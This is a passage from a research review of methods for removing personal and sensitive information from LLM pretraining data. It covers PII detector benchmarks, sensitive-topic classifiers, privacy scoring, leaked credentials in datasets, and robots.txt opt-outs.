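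| Gretel (finance) | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.576 |
| SPY (medical) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |
| SPY (legal) | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter beats Presidio on every row, but it scores far higher on the first dataset than on the rest. On most of these datasets it marks too much. On the medical texts it found 82% of the labelled items, but only 32% of what it marked was labelled.

The filter was least accurate at finding names and addresses. Uppala's average F1 was 0.40 for names and 0.49 for addresses, against 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers. The average for names seems to include general name-recognition tests, for which the filter is poorly suited. On the five datasets of personal data for which Uppala gives separate figures, names average 0.57 and addresses 0.52, still below types with a fixed format, such as email addresses at 0.71.

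### When the cue words are missing

A detector that relies on context should do worse without it. De Bourcy and colleagues tested this with about 3,500 short synthetic examples. Some had an explanation before the identifier ("This is my home landline number:"), some had one after it, and the rest had only the identifier. The table gives recall.

| Type | Cue before | Cue after | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
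| Email address | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Name | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Phone number | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Date | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Secret | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Address | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| All eight types | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The filter found email addresses almost as well without a cue as with one, but it missed two-thirds of phone numbers that lacked one. Some of those misses are defensible, because the filter should mark only private numbers and a bare number might belong to a business. But web pages often present personal details without a nearby cue, in a directory or a table whose heading is far above the entry. Even with a cue, the filter missed more than half of home addresses.

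In another test, an early sentence established that a code word would stand for an account number, and the number came much later. Recall fell as the gap between them grew. This may be partly because each layer of the model can use only the 128 tokens on either side of a given token. However, de Bourcy and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of this kind.

The filter caught some kinds of oddly formatted identifiers much more often than others. It caught 98% of email and web addresses written with "[at]" or "[dot]", which people often do to keep software from collecting them. It caught only 63% of identifiers with unusual spaces and 67% of numbers spelled out as words.

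### Missing an identifier or following another rule

A detector can score low because it misses personal details or because it follows a different rule from the benchmark's about what to mark. SPY, the source of the medical and legal texts above, is a synthetic collection of consultations and questions. Its labels mark a detail as personal only if the detail belongs to the writer. If a patient gives both her own phone number and her brother's, a detector that marks both has made an error under this rule. SPY also contains unusual kinds of account number.

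In OpenAI's test, the unmodified filter had a precision of 0.414 and a recall of 0.795 on SPY, for an F1 of 0.545. De Bourcy and colleagues attribute the low precision to the rule about authors and the imperfect recall to the account numbers. When they retrained the filter on part of SPY's training data, F1 rose to 0.879 with 1% of the data, 0.962 with 10% and 0.983 with half.

Such a fast improvement suggests that the filter could already find most of the identifiers and mainly had to learn whose to mark. Even if every item it wrongly marked was a real detail about somebody else, setting those items aside would raise precision to 1 but leave recall at 0.795, for an F1 of 0.89. Disagreement about whose details to mark can therefore explain at most roughly three-quarters of the filter's shortfall from a perfect F1, and missed items explain the rest.

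SPY's rule would also be a poor choice for pretraining. A filter that followed it would mask a writer's phone number but leave her brother's visible, even though he had no say in whether it was published. The high score after retraining shows that the filter can learn a rule, but not whether the rule is good.

Uppala also found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, needed only about 500 examples labelled by AI4Privacy's rules to outperform the unmodified Privacy Filter on that dataset. On SPY's medical texts, it reached only 0.477 after training on all 3,592 examples. OpenAI's retrained filter scored far higher, but its best version at 10% trained for 39 passes over the data and Uppala's model for three, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models.

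In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) addressed the disagreement by writing detailed definitions of 12 types of identifier and having a language model relabel 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets to match them. They then trained a 141-million-parameter detector on the relabelled examples. They also relabelled two benchmarks and compared the old and new labels.

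On their version of AI4Privacy, the original and new labels differed greatly for five types of identifier, including passport and social security numbers. Depending on the type, between 59% and 86% of the examples labelled in either set were labelled only in the original. One was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which was originally labelled as containing a passport number, though nothing in the sentence points to a passport. A word naming the type of identifier appeared in 54% of the examples labelled in both sets, but in only 0.24% of those labelled only in the original. Two other language models reviewed samples of these disagreements and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time, so many of the removals remain debatable.

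The choice of labels can greatly change a detector's score. On the same output, the new detector's recall for social security numbers was 0.923 under the new labels and 0.237 under the old ones. OpenAI's filter and this detector also have different rules for business phone numbers, which the filter should ignore and the detector should mark.

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) reports unusually low scores. It merged ten datasets and tested eight systems, and the best, Presidio, had an F1 of 0.1385. Jha concludes that each system works only in its own domain, but the benchmark itself partly explains the low scores. About a quarter of the test items are accounting terms from company filings, such as revenue and earnings per share, which are not personal data. One system scored 0.046 even though it had been trained on one of the ten datasets. Presidio's F1 for email addresses was 0.13, although 99% of the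 email addresses it marked in C4 were correct. Such figures probably reflect mismatched labels and strict scoring more than an inability to find email addresses.

De Bourcy and colleagues also mention an internal OpenAI version of the filter with separate labels for private and public addresses, where an official state residence would count as public. This distinction is closer to a normative category than any of Presidio's categories, but they give no accuracy figures for it. OpenAI says in its announcement that it uses a retrained version in its "privacy-preserving workflows", but doesn't specify whether these include pretraining.

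### Languages and scripts

Uppala and OpenAI seem to contradict each other about accuracy in languages other than English. In Uppala's tests, F1 was 0.03 for Ukrainian and 0.04 for Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, compared with an average of 0.21 for seven languages in the Latin alphabet. OpenAI reports 0.90 for Russian and 0.88 for Arabic.

OpenAI's test used synthetic texts containing many kinds of personal data, while Uppala's tested only people's names, using encyclopaedic and news text from a general name-recognition benchmark. Many of the people in such text are presumably public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave unmarked. That would explain why it found only 28% of the names even in English, but not why it did so much worse in Ukrainian.

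The script is a doubtful explanation. Italian and Portuguese scored only 0.05 and 0.07 in Uppala's test, while Hindi scored 0.27, above the Latin average. The test included only one language for each non-Latin script. Hausa, which people usually write in the Latin alphabet, had the lowest F1 in OpenAI's test, at 0.76. Uppala also found no consistent relationship between how many tokens the filter splits a script's words into and how well it does on that script. The most plausible cause is therefore the amount of training text in each language, which outsiders can't measure.

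Other results also show a gap, though a smaller one. With a cue before each identifier, OpenAI's filter had a recall of 0.96 in English and between 0.72 and 0.82 in eleven other languages. De Bourcy and colleagues elsewhere give 0.86 for what appear to be the same English examples, which would narrow the difference considerably. Hsu and Berlin found a gap even among examples on which the old and new labels agreed. For credit card, social security and tax numbers, their detector's recall was at least 0.97 in six European languages but only 0.65 in Hindi and Telugu, so testing it only on European languages would not reveal the problem.

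### Passwords and keys

An API key, a code that lets one program use another's service, often has a distinctive prefix, but a password can be almost anything. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), on a dataset of posts and comments from a social network for AI agents, describes typical patterns for finding both. The team used Presidio's recognisers for formatted items and added its own patterns. One marks "sk-" followed by 20 to 100 characters as a key, and another marks whatever follows the word "password" or its abbreviations. The team masked 48 keys and 140 passwords in 2.66 million pieces of text. These patterns would miss a password that appeared without one of those words.

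On CredData, a collection of code with real and fake credentials, Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the tokens in genuine secrets, and 75% of the tokens it marked were correct. It often got the exact boundaries wrong, so its F1 score for whole items was 0.62.

Credentials are unusual because someone can check a detected one by trying to log in with it. Truffle Security, a company that makes a credential scanner, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and tested the credentials it found. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that 221,303 different credentials in 6,003 datasets still worked. They included 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects, 8,594 database logins and 349 GitHub access tokens, of which 223 allowed their holder to change code.

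As a vendor, Truffle Security benefits from alarming numbers, but a successful login is strong evidence that a credential works. The harm these credentials could do is less certain. Ayrey acknowledges that many of the databases came from tutorials and side projects, and that the median size of one common type was only 2.8 megabytes. Not every dataset on the platform is used for pretraining, either. But the count leaves out expired credentials and any that the scanner missed.

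Someone pasted code containing a working Amazon cloud key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a research dataset and was then copied about 18 times into other datasets. The user could not have removed the key from all those copies, but cancelling it would have made them harmless, whereas a home address can't be cancelled.

### The cost of scanning a whole corpus

Searching text for patterns takes little compute. Elazar and colleagues analysed more than 35 terabytes of text on one machine with 224 processors. Presidio is much slower. The 2023 audit ran it on C4's 365 million documents, but Subramani and colleagues' 2026 paper calls tools of this type "infeasibly slow" for pretraining corpora.

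Hsu and Berlin timed trained classifiers on chatbot conversations, using a single graphics processor. Privacy Filter handled about 6 texts a second and their own, smaller detector about 60. At that speed, Privacy Filter would need about 51 years on one processor, or 19 days on a thousand, to process the 9.7 billion web documents that remained in Olmo 3's data after deduplication. The smaller detector would need about two days on a thousand. Web pages may be longer than these conversations, but larger batches would probably speed up both models. A large developer could afford to run either.

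Hsu and Berlin set their detector's thresholds so that, for each type of identifier, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real conversations. On Olmo 3's documents, the same rate would produce up to 9.7 million false positives for each type. Hsu and Berlin suggest using their detector as a first stage and sending only the texts it flags to a slower model. That would reduce false positives without running the slower model on every text, but it would not recover identifiers that the detector missed.

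## Can a classifier tell facts about a person from a sensitive topic?

An article on the symptoms of schizophrenia covers a sensitive topic, whereas a page reporting that a named accountant has schizophrenia contains sensitive personal information. Both use much the same vocabulary, and the article may well name the psychiatrist who wrote it. To tell them apart, a filter has to determine whether the person named has the illness. Span detectors such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter don't check this, since they mark names and addresses but not diagnoses.

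Minamoto and colleagues tried to distinguish facts about a person from sensitive topics in Japanese web text, using the categories that Japanese law singles out for special care. They trained document classifiers, which give each text a single label. The classifiers did very well in a standard test but far worse on new web pages.

### Building the training data

No public set of labelled examples existed, because the law restricts the use of such information. The team therefore searched for examples in 2.61 million texts from Common Crawl, with an average length of about 2,500 characters. They narrowed these down in three steps:

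- A name detector found people's names in 1.06 million of the texts.
- Two small language models, Swallow and Gemma, looked for a sensitive fact tied to the full name of a living person. Each was unreliable alone. In samples of 100, only 32% of the texts that Swallow flagged were correct, and 11% of Gemma's. The team kept the 2,373 texts that both flagged, counting Gemma's verdict only when its stated confidence was at least 0.8. Of these, 55% were correct.
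- A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the 2,373 candidates. Its instructions told it to reject dead people, fictional characters, and anyone who appeared only as, say, the doctor or supporter of the person concerned. After some manual correction, 1,216 texts remained.

Only three groups had enough examples for training: medical history (377), disability (316) and crime (261, covering suspects, convicts and victims). Social status had six examples and juvenile proceedings had one. Two people checked the 954 texts in the three groups and judged 90% of the labels correct on average. Most of the mislabeled texts contained a sensitive fact but no name identifying the person.

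The team added 8,586 negative examples, which both small models had judged free of sensitive information. This made one in ten training texts positive. The natural rate is far lower, and a classifier trained at that rate might have learned to answer "not sensitive" almost every time.

### From the standard test to fresh web pages

The fast classifier in the study, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees and uses only how prominent each of 2,000 words is in a text. ModernBERT, a language model with 310 million parameters, also takes word order into account. In the standard test, cross-validation, the team split the training data into five parts and tested each part with a classifier trained on the other four. ModernBERT scored above 0.95 on every measure, while LightGBM had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.81.

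Next, the team ran the models on the 1.06 million web texts with names, leaving out those already in the dataset. For each model, two annotators read 50 flagged texts in each of the three categories. The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, which was not trained for the task. The table averages the two annotators' verdicts.

| Model | Sensitive fact about an identifiable person | Related text | Unrelated text | Annotators agreed |
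|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 22% | 67% | 11% | 79% |
| ModernBERT | 46% | 49% | 5% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 21% | 9% | 82% |

With 150 texts per model, the figures in the first column could be off by about eight percentage points either way, so the order of the models is reliable, but not the exact figures. Medical history was the hardest category. Only 35% of ModernBERT's flags for it were correct, compared with 54% for crime and 50% for disability.

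The "related" category covers general writing on the same subject, such as a page about welfare services for disabled people. Minamoto and colleagues also include texts that state a sensitive fact about someone without giving an identifying name, but they don't say how many. Some of ModernBERT's 49% are therefore errors on texts that lack only a name. A few of these might count as correct under European law, which protects people whom a reader could identify by other means.

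LightGBM is also much faster than ModernBERT. The team estimated that LightGBM could label a corpus of 184 million texts within a day on eight processor cores, while ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight GPUs. They had optimised neither. ModernBERT's speed would still be manageable for a large developer, since a thousand GPUs would probably finish in under a day.

### Why so many flagged texts were wrong

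Minamoto and colleagues think that the classifiers learned to recognise sensitive topics but not whether a text links them to a person. The figures fit this explanation well. If related texts counted as correct, about 95% of what ModernBERT flagged would be correct, which is close to its precision in cross-validation. The words that most influenced LightGBM also suggest that it learned topics. They included "arrest", "trial" and "police" for crime, and "hospital", "cancer" and "symptom" for medical history. Some of the words were noise, such as "sport", "tournament" and "car" for disability.

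LightGBM could hardly have learned the link, because it doesn't use word order. "Officer Tanaka arrested the suspect" and "The officer arrested suspect Tanaka" contain the same words, but only the second identifies Tanaka as a suspect. ModernBERT uses word order, so its errors are more likely to come from its training.

The negative examples were probably too easy. Gemma had flagged 72,262 texts, most of them wrongly, and presumably many of these were general articles about illness or crime. The team accepted as negatives only texts that both small models had passed, which excluded most of these hard cases. It also excluded about 1,150 texts that both small models had flagged but the large model then rejected, which would have made excellent negatives. A classifier trained without such cases can do well by detecting the subject alone. Cross-validation could not expose the problem, because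 the test portions had the same kind of easy negatives. Minamoto and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results optimistic, but they have not retrained the classifiers with harder negatives to find out.

Low prevalence also lowers precision, and the study's counts allow an estimate of how much. If Gemma was right about 11% of the 72,262 texts it flagged, the texts with names included nearly 8,000 with sensitive personal information. Assuming that about four-fifths of these fell into the three trained categories, as in the final dataset, the prevalence of those categories was around 0.6%, plus whatever Gemma missed. A classifier with 95% precision and recall when one text in ten is positive wrongly flags about 0.56% of the negatives. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the same classifier would have a precision of about 51%. Because Gemma's 11% comes from only 100 texts, any precision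 from 36% to 63% is plausible, but ModernBERT's 46% is well within that range.

So the rarity of these categories could by itself explain most of the drop, but it doesn't explain which mistakes the classifier makes. Most web pages have nothing to do with illness, disability or crime, so a classifier that erred at random would mostly flag unrelated pages. Only about one in eleven of ModernBERT's mistakes involved an unrelated page. The classifier goes wrong on texts where it confuses a sensitive topic with facts about a person, and these texts make up a large share of everything it flags because true cases are rare.

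The 1,216 texts that survived every step are only about 15% of the nearly 8,000 that Gemma seems to have found. ModernBERT's recall above 0.95 therefore applies to cases clear enough for three language models to agree on, and nobody has measured its recall on the others.

### Adding a second stage

Minamoto and colleagues propose using the fast classifiers, which are good at detecting topics, to select all texts on the sensitive subjects. A stronger model would then read only those texts and decide which contain a fact about an identifiable person.

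For the first stage, they combined LightGBM with another fast classifier and flagged a text if either one did. After tuning, this raised recall in cross-validation to 0.91, at a precision of 0.85. At the prevalence estimated above, LightGBM alone would pass on only roughly 2% of the texts with names, or about 1% of the whole corpus. A second model as slow as ModernBERT could process those in less than a day on eight GPUs, though one the size of gpt-oss-120b would take longer.

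As in Hsu and Berlin's two-stage scheme for identifiers, using two stages lowers recall. If the first stage finds 91% of the sensitive texts and the second recognises 90% of those, together they find 82%.

Precision would depend almost entirely on the second model, which would receive all the hard cases. Suppose gpt-oss-120b were the second model, and the first stage removed every unrelated text that it would have wrongly flagged, without losing any correct ones. Its precision would rise from 70% to 70/(70 + 21), or about 77%. Adding a first stage would therefore make an accurate model affordable to run, but gpt-oss-120b would still not be very accurate. Newer models would presumably do better, but Minamoto and colleagues have not yet tested a second stage with any model.

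### Training on near misses

If easy negatives are part of the problem, one fix is to collect harder ones. Gambarelli, Gangemi and Tripodi did this for English in *Is Your Model Sensitive?* (2022). Their dataset, SPeDaC, has 10,675 sentences, about half of them sensitive. They chose the other half to contain the same expressions in a harmless context. For example, "I'm 33 years old now" is sensitive, but a sentence about a style of painting that is "80 years old" is not. The best model classified 98.2% of the test sentences correctly.

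This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two halves differ in other ways. Gambarelli and colleagues usually required the sensitive sentences to be about the writer, so the word "I" is a strong clue. There are other clues too, since a simple classifier based on word counts reached 93% even though preprocessing removed very common words, which normally include "I". Much of the task evidently didn't require understanding who the fact was about. The sentences also come without any information that would identify the writer, and the 61 categories include hair colour and favourite food, so "sensitive" here is much broader than in law.

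Petrolini, Cagnoni and Mordonini (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Sensitive Data Using Transformer-Based Classifiers*, trained a classifier to detect sensitive topics, using Reddit posts from forums about politics, health, religion and sexuality, with posts on general topics as negatives. It reached an F1 of 0.95. They then counted a document as sensitive if it contained both a sensitive topic and any personal data, even if the two were unconnected. Under this rule, a news story quoting a named minister on hospital funding would count as sensitive. They chose the rule to minimize missed cases and recommended that later work examine the relationship between topic and person.

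*ReCoPII* (2026) describes a way to generate training texts in which the relations between people and details are known in advance. A program plans the relations, and a language model writes sentences to insert into existing documents, with placeholders for the details. Code then fills in the details and labels each relation for privacy, so the same type of detail can be private in one sentence and harmless in another. A second language model checks the text without seeing the planned labels. This method should supply the near misses that the Japanese training data lacked. However, the invented sentences may have patterns of their own, as SPeDaC's selected sentences did.

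### Scoring how private a text is

Another approach is to score how private a text is instead of assigning it to a category. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had people and language models rate texts from 1 ("harmless") to 5 ("extremely private"). The texts came from ten sources, including emails, reviews and mental health forums.

In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) made such ratings practical to apply to a corpus. They had Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, rate 200,000 texts on the same scale, then trained a model of about 150 million parameters to reproduce the ratings. On texts that people had also rated, the small model's ratings were slightly closer to the human average than the large model's.

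However, the scale combines how easily a reader could identify someone with how intimate the subject is. One example rated 5 is a forum post that describes a lifetime of anxiety and depression but contains no names. A business email that names several companies and addresses its recipient by first name is rated 3. A pipeline that deleted everything rated 4 or above would therefore remove the anonymous post and keep the email.

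The score responds to identifying details. Loiseau and colleagues applied their model to 555 court documents in which experts had marked direct identifiers, such as names, and indirect ones, such as age and profession. The average score was 3.25. Masking only the direct identifiers lowered it to 2.91, masking only the indirect ones lowered it to 3.02, and masking both lowered it to 1.39. Masking 30% of the words at random raised it to 3.56, so the model was not just reacting to blanks. But masking more than 20,000 phrases across the documents also removes much of their subject matter, so the test cannot separate the effect of identifying details from the effect of topic. Loiseau and colleagues leave that to future work, and suggest using the score to send risky texts to human reviewers before training.

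### Real and hypothetical disclosures

Even a sentence that connects a person with a sensitive detail may not disclose anything. It might be a denial, a joke or an example in a training manual. Users of a self-disclosure detection tool in *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (2024) wanted it to distinguish facts from hypotheticals, fictional characters and details that a writer had deliberately altered.

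*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a benchmark of 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages. Each marked detail has a label for whether the text discloses it. "Religion: Hindu" in an employee's record is a disclosure, as is "diagnosed with asthma", but the word "religion" in a policy on hate speech and the phrase "medical information required" are not.

The benchmark's most sensitive details include health, religion, crime and similar facts, but also dates of birth. In a sample of 1,000 records, Presidio found 7% of these details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 57%, mostly through its broad labels for identification and account numbers, but it did poorly on categories such as religion. Two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%. Vats and colleagues warn that generated text may state such facts more plainly than real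 text does.

These figures measure only recall, so we can't tell from them whether a detector mistakes a topic for a disclosure. We would also need to know how often each detector treats the hypothetical mentions as real. Vats and colleagues label those mentions but report no separate results for them.

### Describing a harm and promoting it

Filters for harmful content face a similar problem, because they must distinguish pages that promote a harm from pages that only discuss it. A page that explains how to prevent suicide uses many of the same words as one that encourages it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) therefore uses three labels instead of two: "safe" for pages unrelated to a harm, "topical" for pages that discuss one, and "toxic" for pages that promote or commit it. It applies them to five kinds of harm, including self-harm, sexual content, and hate and violence.

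They estimate that 3.9% of the pages in FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, are toxic and 10.6% are topical. A filter that could not distinguish the two would delete almost three legitimate pages for every toxic one. For hate and violence alone, the ratio is nearly twelve to one.

Mendu and colleagues wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o to detect toxic pages and tested it on 491 pages labelled by experts. Its precision was 0.87 and its recall was 0.79. For sexual content both figures were close to 0.9, but for hate and violence they were 0.73 and 0.61. The web has a smaller share of toxic pages than this test set, which would lower precision, but also a smaller share of harmless pages that resemble toxic ones, which would raise it.

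Mendu and colleagues then used the prompt's labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier of 149 million parameters, small enough to run on a whole corpus. It had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 against the prompt's own labels. Unlike the Japanese classifiers, it had thousands of on-topic pages in its training data with a label of their own. That probably helped, although they did not train a version without those pages for comparison. HarmFormer still did poorly on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.44. Most of the false positives were pages that only reported an incident, such as a news story quoting a hateful statement.

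Automated moderation systems make the same mistake. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) shows that they censor posts that quote hateful language to oppose it, and that teaching them the difference between using and mentioning words helps. But people can also use quotation to disguise their own hatred, so a filter that allows every quoted statement would let some hatred through.

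### How far human disagreement limits accuracy

A classifier's score depends on human labels, so annotators who disagree put a ceiling on it. A simple model gives a sense of how low that ceiling is. Suppose two annotators each misjudge a share e of the texts, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = (1 − e)² + e².

The annotators who checked the texts ModernBERT flagged agreed on 85% of them, which implies that each annotator's error rate, e, was about 8%. If every flagged text had been sensitive, a typical annotator would therefore have confirmed about 92% of them. Annotators confirmed only 46%, so their errors explain little of the shortfall. The estimate of e would be too low if the annotators shared the same misconceptions, because they would then agree on wrong answers.

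Raw agreement can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for chance. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table compares several of the judgments described above.

| Question | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain legally sensitive information about an identifiable person? | 954 preselected Japanese texts | 93%, kappa 0.61 |
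| Is the sentence sensitive? | 100 sentences from SPeDaC | alpha 0.73 |
| Is the page safe, topical or toxic? | 491 web pages | alpha 0.77 |
| Does the text really disclose the detail? | 510 details in synthetic records | over 99% with the existing label |
| Is the detail of high, medium or low sensitivity? | The same 510 details | 90.5%, kappa 0.25 |
| How private is the text, from 1 to 5? | 250 texts, 677 raters | alpha 0.39 |

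The studies differ too much for a strict ranking. For example, experts labelled the web pages, members of the public rated texts from 1 to 5, and the people who checked the synthetic records confirmed or rejected existing labels. Even so, people seem to agree more on whether a text meets a definition than on how sensitive it is.

The comments that Meisenbacher and colleagues collected suggest why. One rater wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Another judged mostly by topic and considered mental health more private than reviews. The two would rate an anonymous post about depression very differently, and both ratings would follow the instructions. A legal definition that requires an identifiable person removes this disagreement but leaves borderline cases, such as whether someone harmed in a war is a victim of crime. The Japanese annotators agreed only 69% of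 the time on the crime-victim category.

On general privacy scores, models may already be close to the limit set by disagreement among people. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that pairs of human raters agreed at 0.54 on average, and Loiseau and colleagues' small model agreed with individual raters at 0.51. The model agreed much more with the average rating (0.74), because averaging over about 55 people per text cancels out much of their disagreement. A filter built on that average would reflect typical opinion and give little protection to someone who considers a fact far more private than most people do.

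## Can a pipeline recognise text shared under restrictions?

A text may include a name or a diagnosis, but it usually doesn't include the terms on which someone shared that information. Those terms may be on a login screen, in a forum's rules or in an understanding between friends. To recognise contextually restricted text, a pipeline therefore needs provenance, a record of where a text came from and on what terms someone published it. The wording helps only when it repeats those terms, as a confidentiality notice does.

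### Which signals reach the training data

Some information about a text's source survives collection. FineWeb-Edu stores the exact address and crawl date of every text, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Common Crawl also archives sites' robots.txt files. But these records describe where the crawler found the text, which may not be where the author posted it.

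| Signal | For the original page | For a copy on another site |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Often kept | Address of the copy |
| Date | Date of the crawl | Date when the crawler found the copy |
| robots.txt | Available separately, by site | Rules of the copying site |
| Login or paywall | Seldom recorded | No trace |
| Licence | Sometimes a notice on the page | May be missing or false |
| Site type | Inferable from address and layout | Often different |

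Access restrictions leave the least trace. A crawler that never logs in collects only what any visitor can read, so text from behind a login enters a corpus mainly after somebody copies or leaks it, and by then nothing marks it as private. Paywalls are hard to interpret because many paywalled sites also publish free articles. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) estimated that sites with some kind of paywall supplied about 4% of the tokens in C4 and 11% of those in Dolma. Presumably most of those pages were free to read, so a filter that excluded every paywalled site would remove them too.

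### How websites opt out

A robots.txt file names crawlers and lists the parts of a site that each should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the files. Many site owners began to use robots.txt against AI training in 2023, after OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would respect it. Longpre and colleagues found that, in three popular corpora, the share of tokens from sites that fully blocked at least one AI developer or web archive rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024.

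Longpre and colleagues also classified the sites' terms of service. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, roughly nine times the share that robots.txt fully blocked. How much text counts as restricted therefore depends heavily on which document a developer treats as the owner's decision. Pipelines use robots.txt because a program can read it easily, but terms of service can include conditions that robots.txt can't express, such as permission for non-commercial use only.

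Restrictions have since spread. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked GPTBot in September 2025, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu texts from popular sites, they also found that more than 20% of the tokens Common Crawl had collected before 2024 came from pages that had blocked its crawler by August 2025. In IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a 2026 tracker from a standards body for the news industry, 41.3% of sites block Common Crawl.

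Some kinds of site opt out much more often than others. Among news outlets that a rating service considered highly factual, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, against 3.7% of those with the lowest rating. A quality filter might not reveal the loss of text from highly rated outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier on samples of FineWeb and found that the share of text it rated as educational had risen slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

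Even a clear opt-out may not be the site owner's decision. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) separates files that a site owner wrote from files that came with a platform. Some hosting companies, such as Shoptet and IdoSell, include an opt-out unless the customer changes it, while Squarespace offers one as a setting. Owners also make mistakes when they write the files themselves. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites blocked two crawler names that Anthropic didn't recognise but not its actual crawler, so taken literally, their files would permit Anthropic's crawling.

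The robots.txt format is improving. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a line, introduced by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that states separate preferences for search, AI training and use in AI answers. But whoever runs the site still sets these preferences, and Anna Keller, the invented patient who described her illness in a closed support forum, cannot edit the forum's file.

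### Excluding whole sites

The easiest way to act on provenance is to discard every page from certain sites. OpenAI (2025) says that, as of August 2025, it takes steps early in its pipeline to exclude sources that restrict access and sites that mainly aggregate personal or sensitive information. It then removes duplicates and runs a tool called Privacy Filter to mask personal details in what remains. That tool is presumably an earlier version of the detector OpenAI released in 2026, so at least one version did run on pretraining data. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many sites it excludes or how it decides that a source restricts access.

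Excluding people-search sites makes sense because nearly every page on them is about a private person. Excluding a whole site works less well when it contains both permitted and forbidden pages. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another language model, describes a copyright filter that removes everything from listed publishers, including nature.com and sciencedirect.com. The filter also uses pattern matching to remove records that contain a copyright symbol, the phrase "All rights reserved" or a licence statement, and a classifier contributes to an overall risk score.

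These rules would flag some text that anyone may reuse, since both publishers host open-access papers and a Creative Commons notice is a licence statement. The list and the patterns would miss a pirated chapter posted without its copyright notice on an unlisted site, although the classifier might catch it.

### Applying opt-outs to old crawls

Common Crawl obeys the robots.txt file in place when it visits a site, so its older snapshots contain many pages from sites that have since opted out. The developers of Apertus, an open model from Swiss public institutions, applied the newer rules to the older text (*Apertus*, 2025). They ranked sites by how much text each contributes to two large web corpora, took the top million for English and the top million for other languages, and downloaded every robots.txt file they could reach in January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the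 blocked pages from all snapshots between 2013 and 2024.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones, and the team still trained on 15 trillion tokens. However, the team treated a missing file as permission, so sites that had gone offline stayed in. Sites too small to make either list presumably stayed in too, probably including small forums and personal blogs.

Honouring opt-outs removes little data partly because developers treat silence as consent. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of their model that is also trained on images, some of them from MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with pictures. Removing the sites known to have opted out cut MINT-1T by about 2%. Keeping only sites that appeared in the team's robots.txt database would have cut it by about 96%. The developers therefore had no evidence of whether the owners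 consented for roughly 94% of the collection.

Some other image datasets kept only the address of the server that hosted each picture, not the page where it appeared. Xu and colleagues reported that they could not apply site-level opt-outs to these datasets.

A new opt-out also can't undo earlier training. Apertus 1.5 started from the weights of the first version, so it would have kept what that version learned from a site that opted out between the two, even with the site removed from the new training data.

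### What honouring opt-outs costs

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how leaving out restricted text affects performance. The team, several of whom also worked on Apertus, trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the other on a version with 8% fewer tokens, which excluded pages that site owners had blocked by January 2025.

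The model trained on unfiltered data averaged 42.5% over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the one trained on filtered data averaged 42.8%. The filtered-data model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, where it scored 5.3 points higher for no obvious reason. Without that test, it is 0.3 points behind. The difference is small either way, and it stayed small when the team also removed 1,158 news sites, which lowered the average to 42.6%.

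Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular sources, not of having less text overall. A smaller total would matter more to a developer who already uses nearly all the text available.

The clearest loss from excluding blocked pages was in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on another 100 billion, either with or without the blocked medical pages. Including those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a much shorter run, including them lowered the first score by 0.4 points and raised the second by 0.6, which could easily be noise. The gap may widen with more training, but the study tested only one size of model.

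### Copies that escape the filter

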